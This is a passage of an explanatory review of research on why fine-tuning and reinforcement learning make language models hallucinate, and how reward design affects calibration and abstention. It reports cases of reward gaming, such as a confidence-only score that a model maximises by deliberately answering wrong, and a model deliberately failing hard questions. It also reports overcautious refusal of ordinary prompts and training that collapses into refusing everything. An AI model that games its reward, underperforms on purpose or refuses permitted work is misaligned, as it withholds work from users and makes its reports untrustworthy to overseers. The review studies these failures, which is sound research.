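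Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate these explanations. They define a hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. In most of their experiments, they used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other facts it knew well, which they had held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% in the first one or two passes, while the model learned the question-and-answer format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at about 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended 11 to 12 points lower when trained with unknown facts than without them.

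The experimenters prevented most of this loss with a form of self-distillation. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model, taken after one pass over the known facts. Unlike the teacher in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, it had no extra information. Training then continued on all the facts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. Held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% without the penalty.

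Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the loss. If behavior cloning is responsible, the model has learned to answer without knowing, and training on any set of unknown facts should do similar damage. If the model is running out of capacity, the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If new facts interfere with old ones, the damage should be worst where the two have similar internal representations.

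To tell these apart, they taught the model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 invented facts of the form "place X is in country Y". In one condition, the places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both conditions. Accuracy on the held-out facts dropped by 39 points with a million invented names, but by at most 4 points with identifiers, regardless of how many facts were taught.

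They also made partly scrambled names, and trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name. Before training, they measured how similar the model's representations of these names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction.

| Kind of place name | Similarity to real cities | Drop on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
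| Invented name, two pieces scrambled | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented name, one piece scrambled | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain the pattern, they treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, in which each place has a vector *k* and each country a vector *u*. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of country *y* as an answer for Milan by roughly

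η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the country vectors weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors align. The first bracket is the strength of the push toward an answer, and the second is the overlap between the two places. An identifier produces an equally strong push but overlaps less with Milan, so less of the push reaches it. When enough of these pushes add up, Greece overtakes Italy and the model has forgotten where Milan is.

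Other measurements fit this account. The internal representations of held-out places drifted by about 5% in the first pass under every condition. With invented names, the drift later grew to about 11%, but it stayed near 5% with identifiers or with invented names and self-distillation. Penalizing changes to the network's weights instead of its outputs left the forgetting at about 10 points.

This is strong evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, and it counts heavily against the capacity explanation. It counts less against the behavior cloning explanation, because a habit of guessing could also spread more easily between similar names than from "Loc_fcfb46ee" to Milan, and a penalty that holds the outputs in place would also suppress a new habit. Kaplan and colleagues note that the explanations aren't mutually exclusive.

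More importantly, the experiments measure a different effect from the one Gao described. The model could answer every held-out question before training, whereas Gao's argument concerns confident guesses about facts the model never learned. In one experiment, when the researchers updated only the network's attention layers, the model kept 93% of the held-out facts but learned only 1% of the 8,000 unknown ones. By the researchers' definition, this nearly solves the problem. But the model still got 99% of the unknown questions wrong, and nothing in its training had taught it to answer "I don't know." Self-distillation has the same limit, because the frozen copy it preserves had also seen only questions with answers.

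The model also forgot less when the training data was more ordinary. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, its accuracy on 229 held-out questions ended 7.4 percentage points below its peak, but only 2.6 points (about six questions) below the original model's.

### Fitting the demonstrations to the model

Gao's remedy in theory was to give the model everything the demonstrator knows. *Stick to What You Know*, from August 2026, instead removes from the demonstrations whatever the model doesn't know. The experimenters started with 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. In their most effective method, a stronger model split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The experimenters then asked Qwen 3 4B, the model they were going to train, each question twice.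 If Qwen couldn't recall a claim consistently, the stronger model rewrote the answer without that claim, or replaced the answer with a refusal if too little was left. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge remained.

They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people. The person's Wikipedia article supported 36% of the claims from the model trained on the original answers and 56% of those from the model trained on the rewritten answers. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. The biographies that each model did write contained about 10 supported claims on average, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8. Part of that drop came from skipping obscure people, about whom the first model had made up the most.

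Because the rewritten data contained more refusals, the model might simply have learned to refuse more. To check this, the experimenters fixed the training data at 1,777 answers and 302 refusals and varied only which claims the answers contained.

| Known claims, as a share of those requiring knowledge | Refusals in 500 biographies | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
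| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one whose answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. This fits the control experiment by Kang and colleagues, since a refusal teaches a model little about the limits of its knowledge if the other examples go beyond those limits. The result also supports Gao's doubt about closing the gap only partway, because a half-matched set of demonstrations did barely better than an unmatched one. The sets differed in one other way, since the answers with only known claims were somewhat longer.

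Matching also made the model too cautious on some prompts. Its refusal rate on questions about invented concepts rose from 44% to 66%, but a larger share of its refusals were to questions that had an answer. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them creative-writing tasks.

It is also unclear how well a model should know a fact before it appears in the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues got their best overall accuracy, 43.6%, by training on facts that the model got right only some of the time. Training only on facts it always got right gave 40.5%, mainly because the model then did worse on facts it had only sometimes got right.

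## Whether reinforcement learning makes a model act on what it knows

Developers have to find out what a model knows before they can write demonstrations that match its knowledge. Reinforcement learning skips this step, because the model gives its own answers and a grader scores them. Gao assumes that a consistently overconfident or underconfident model earns less reward, so training should push it toward calibrated behavior. Whether this happens depends on how the grader scores a wrong answer compared with an honest "I don't know".

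### What an error has to cost

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and abstaining earns 0. By answering, a model with a chance *q* of being right earns on average

*q* − λ(1 − *q*),

which is above 0 only when *q* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). If errors cost nothing (λ = 0), a model that is 30% sure should guess, since the guess is worth 0.3 points on average. If λ = 1, the threshold is 50%. The same guess then loses 0.4 points on average, and the model should abstain. At the railway desk, where an error cost 3 points, the formula gives the 75% found earlier.

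Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine set λ to 0. These tests mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt, and developers who optimize for these tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is the formula above solved for λ. A threshold of 90%, for example, means a penalty of 9 points. They call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers or abstains correctly at every stated threshold, which is close to what Gao meant by calibration.

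Right-or-wrong grading encourages the behaviors in Gao's examples better than it encourages abstention. When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that gets 60% of multiplications right unaided earns 0.6 on average by guessing, but 0.9 by using the calculator, because the calculator leads to a right answer. Asking a question can also raise the model's reward. This incentive disappears when the model has nothing to consult and nobody to ask, because its only alternative to guessing is then to decline.

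### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an apparent counterexample. OpenAI tested the model before and after post-training, which included RLHF, on a set of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. For each question, the experimenters recorded the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D, then checked how often answers with a given probability were right. The probabilities matched the share of correct answers closely before post-training and much less well afterwards. The model was better calibrated when it had been trained only to predict text, which seems to be the reverse of what Gao expected.

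But OpenAI measured calibrated prediction, and Gao's claim is about behavior. A simplified case shows how the two can come apart. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that scores best gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and r(y) is the average reward for the answer. Suppose the starting model is 60% sure of A and 40% sure of B, a right answer earns 1, and β is 0.1. The trained model then gives A a probability of about 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. It chooses A more often, which is sensible if it has to answer, but its probabilities now overstate how sure it should be. GPT-4's actual reward was more complicated than this, and its reward model may not have favored correct letters at all.

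Accurate probabilities don't prevent confident errors, either. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued that a good predictor of text will make things up even under ideal conditions, and that post-training reduces this but makes the model somewhat less calibrated. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to invent at least 20% of birthdays.

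On behavior, OpenAI said only that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong and doesn't take care to double-check its work when it is likely to make a mistake. This suggests that the RLHF of the time had not produced calibrated behavior, but it doesn't show whether the pretrained model behaved any better. On MMLU, post-training made the model's probabilities less reliable, a drawback that Gao's post doesn't mention. A developer could have used the original probabilities to decide when the model should abstain.

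*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model: the pretrained one, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimization, which trains on human preferences without a separate reward model. The pretrained and SFT-only versions were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes this to the loss used in pretraining and SFT, which rewards accurate probabilities, unlike the loss used in preference training. This agrees with the earlier analysis of the office clone, whose probabilities were accurate even though it behaved badly.

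### When training removes refusals

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) provides more direct evidence about behavior. They trained four models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition math problems, then gave them problems that had no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On one set of such problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell in all four models. The formula predicts this for λ = 0, since training never rewarded a refusal.

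They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the model a point for refusing them. The same Qwen model now refused 85% of the unanswerable problems. Although it had trained only on math, it also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9% with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

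This achievement is weaker than the refusal rates make it seem. On solvable problems, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so a model that understood a problem but couldn't solve it could only gain by guessing. The training rewarded models for spotting defective questions, not for judging their own chances of answering correctly. Song and colleagues also tested refusals only on unanswerable factual questions, so the 99% could partly reflect a model that refuses factual questions too readily.

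*Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) comes closer to Gao's wish that models ask for the information they lack. It gives a model 0.3 points for refusing an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if the model also correctly identifies the missing information. But the model loses 1 point for refusing a solvable question and none for answering it wrongly, so this reward also favors guessing once the model recognizes that a question has an answer.

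### Rewards for calibrated behavior

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the λ = 1 reward directly in *TruthRL*. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that draws a group of responses to the same question and scores each one relative to the others. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
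|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL, abstaining scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, abstaining scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last two rows differ only in the score for abstaining. Changing it reduced wrong answers by about 43 percentage points and right answers by about 6. Right answers fell further for a Qwen model, from 28.6% to 18.6%.

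The third row is the kind of imitation described in the previous section, with demonstrations fitted to the model. Wei and colleagues labeled a fact unknown if the model failed to produce it in 256 tries. The model trained this way abstained about as often as the one in the last row, but it got far fewer questions right and more wrong. The model apparently learned more about where to abstain from practice on its own answers than from the relabeled demonstrations, which supports Gao's expectation for a reward that penalizes errors.

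But a reward with λ = 1 trains a model to use only one threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, drawing a random threshold for each training question and stating it in the prompt. This failed in preliminary experiments, where the threshold had little effect on the model's behavior and the model refused too often even when errors carried no penalty.

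They then had the model answer every question and state a confidence *p*. Averaging the reward over all thresholds gives

*R* = *v* − (*p* − *v*)²,

where *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = *q*. A scoring rule with this property, that honest reporting is the uniquely best policy, is called strictly proper. The best achievable reward is then *q*², so the model also gains by being right more often.

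Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on math problems, then tested it on 100 very hard new ones. Its calibration error (roughly, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.177, compared with 0.560 for the same model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 39.5% compared with 36.1%. On obscure factual questions, which were not part of the training, the calibration error fell from 0.821 in the original model to 0.459, about the same as for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trained model got only about 6% of these questions right, so an error that large means it was still badly overconfident.

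*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refines the reward used in *TruthRL* for models that answer from retrieved documents. The new reward is lower for a wrong answer if the model gave the answer's words a high probability, and higher for abstaining if most of the model's other attempts at the question failed. Averaged over three question sets, the share of given answers that were right rose from 64.6% with the simpler reward to 68.7% with the new one for a Llama model, and from 60.3% to 65.2% for a Qwen model.

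Llama, though, mostly just became more cautious. The share of questions it got wrong fell by about 6 percentage points, but so did the share it got right, so the two methods tie if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. The Qwen model gave fewer wrong answers and more right ones. CalibraRL also reduced calibration error by 30.8% relative to the untrained models, which doesn't show an advantage over other rewards.

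### Goodharting and the penalty Gao proposed

All these experiments use questions with known answers, which leaves less room for goodharting than a reward model fitted to human preferences does. Even so, a sensible-looking score can reward wrong answers. Suppose developers drop the first *v* from the formula above and reward only accurate confidence, with a score of 1 − (*p* − *v*)². An honest model that is right 40% of the time averages 0.76. If it lowers its accuracy to 10% and reports this honestly, it averages 0.91. It can get the maximum score of 1 by making sure that its answer is wrong and reporting zero confidence.

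Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, point out this flaw and prove that adding a reward for correctness fixes it, as long as correctness counts for more than the confidence score. The reward used by Wu and colleagues just misses this condition because it weights the two equally. It gives almost no push to improve on questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

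With a learned reward model, the danger grows with the distance the model travels from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments with a "gold" reward model standing in for human judges, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

*d*(*a* − *b* log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The score peaks where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1 and declines after that. Besides finding that a KL penalty didn't improve this curve, they cautioned against treating KL divergence as a measure of how hard a model has been optimized. A model can change a great deal in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can matter a lot.

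This is close to Gao's earlier objection to the standard penalty. Gao proposed making only corrections to calibration cheap, but gave no formula. For a model that either answers or abstains, an identity that Che and colleagues use suggests one. The KL divergence of a whole response splits into

D(decision) + P(answer) D(answers) + P(abstain) D(refusals),

where the first term measures the change in how often the model answers, and the other two measure changes in what it says once it has decided. The standard penalty charges for all three. Gao's version could charge little for the first and a lot for the others. In the earlier example, moving from hedging 10% of the time to 50% would then cost almost nothing instead of 0.51, while a new habit of opening with compliments would stay expensive.

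The weakness of giving the decision term little weight is that the model could then refuse everything with little penalty. The penalty would need a way to distinguish better calibration from worse, and only the reward could provide that in training.

### How penalizing errors can silence a model

In August 2026, Che and colleagues showed that even the standard penalty may not prevent this. Suppose the model answers with probability *s* = σ(*v*), where *v* is a number that training can raise or lower and σ converts it to a probability. The reward pushes *v* with a force of

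*s*(1 − *s*)[(1 + λ)*q* − λ],

and a KL penalty of strength β pulls it back toward its starting value *v*₀ with a force of

β*s*(1 − *s*)(*v* − *v*₀).

The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the model gets closer to never answering, the reward that should make it answer easy questions and the penalty that should keep it near its starting behavior both weaken.

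In one of their simulations, the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the other half. λ is 4.5, so the model should answer only when it is more than 82% sure. Answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question, while answering only the first half gains about 0.2, the best possible result. But the decisions on all questions share parameters, so the large losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. It ends up refusing everything and scores 0, which is worse than the best policy but looks like progress to a developer watching the average reward rise from −1.5.

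The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited signal of confidence, and the model learns abstention as an action. It doesn't happen when every question has a separate parameter. It also doesn't happen in the simulation when λ = 1, because answering everything then gains points.

Che and colleagues reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, restricting its first token to "answer" or "refuse". They tracked 500 questions that the model could usually answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the probability of answering stayed at 100%. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the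 probability also collapsed within ten steps, stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered.

The method in *TruthRL* did not run into this problem, and Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions were easy enough that answering all of them would gain points. That explanation is doubtful for the version without retrieval. On one of the test sets, a Llama model that answered every question got only 42.8% right, which loses points at λ = 1, yet the model trained by Wei and colleagues still answered more than half of that set. The free-form refusals in *TruthRL* may behave differently from a forced choice on the first token, the only kind of refusal Che and colleagues tested.

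Their solution is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a strictly proper score for that confidence. Developers choose a threshold only after training, then withhold answers whose confidence falls below it. Because the model can't avoid the penalty by abstaining, a bad confidence report keeps producing a signal that corrects it. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered at deployment rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The experimenters used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they haven't shown that the model could state it in words. Results from Wu and colleagues are encouraging here, since their model did write out its confidence and succeeded where training on explicit thresholds had failed.

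### The case for imitation

One argument for not relying on reinforcement learning at all is that imitation works nearly as well and is less likely to produce harmful actions that nobody anticipated. It appears in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post by Paul Christiano. An imitator gives little probability to anything its demonstrators would not do, whereas a model in reinforcement learning tries variations and keeps whatever scores well, including strategies its developers never considered. A small example is deliberately failing hard questions in order to predict the failure accurately, which ordinary human demonstrations would not teach.

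The claim that imitation works nearly as well as reinforcement learning doesn't fit the evidence on abstention, where the Llama model trained on relabeled answers did clearly worse than the one trained with a suitable reward. The safety argument is stronger, but it covers only harmful actions that the model invents. Suppose an engineer deletes old files after checking that a backup exists, but the recorded demonstrations don't show the check. A clone may then delete files that have no backup. It is copying the engineer, and the action is harmful only because the clone lacks the engineer's knowledge, which is the problem Gao described.

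Gao expected that the usual combination, imitation followed by some reinforcement learning, could have the problems of either method, both or neither, depending on how much the reinforcement learning is allowed to change. Developers could limit that change by leaving the imitated answers as they are and using outcomes to train only a separate confidence report. The answers would not become more accurate, but training would have little opportunity to produce new harmful actions, because the model could earn more reward only by adjusting its reported confidence.
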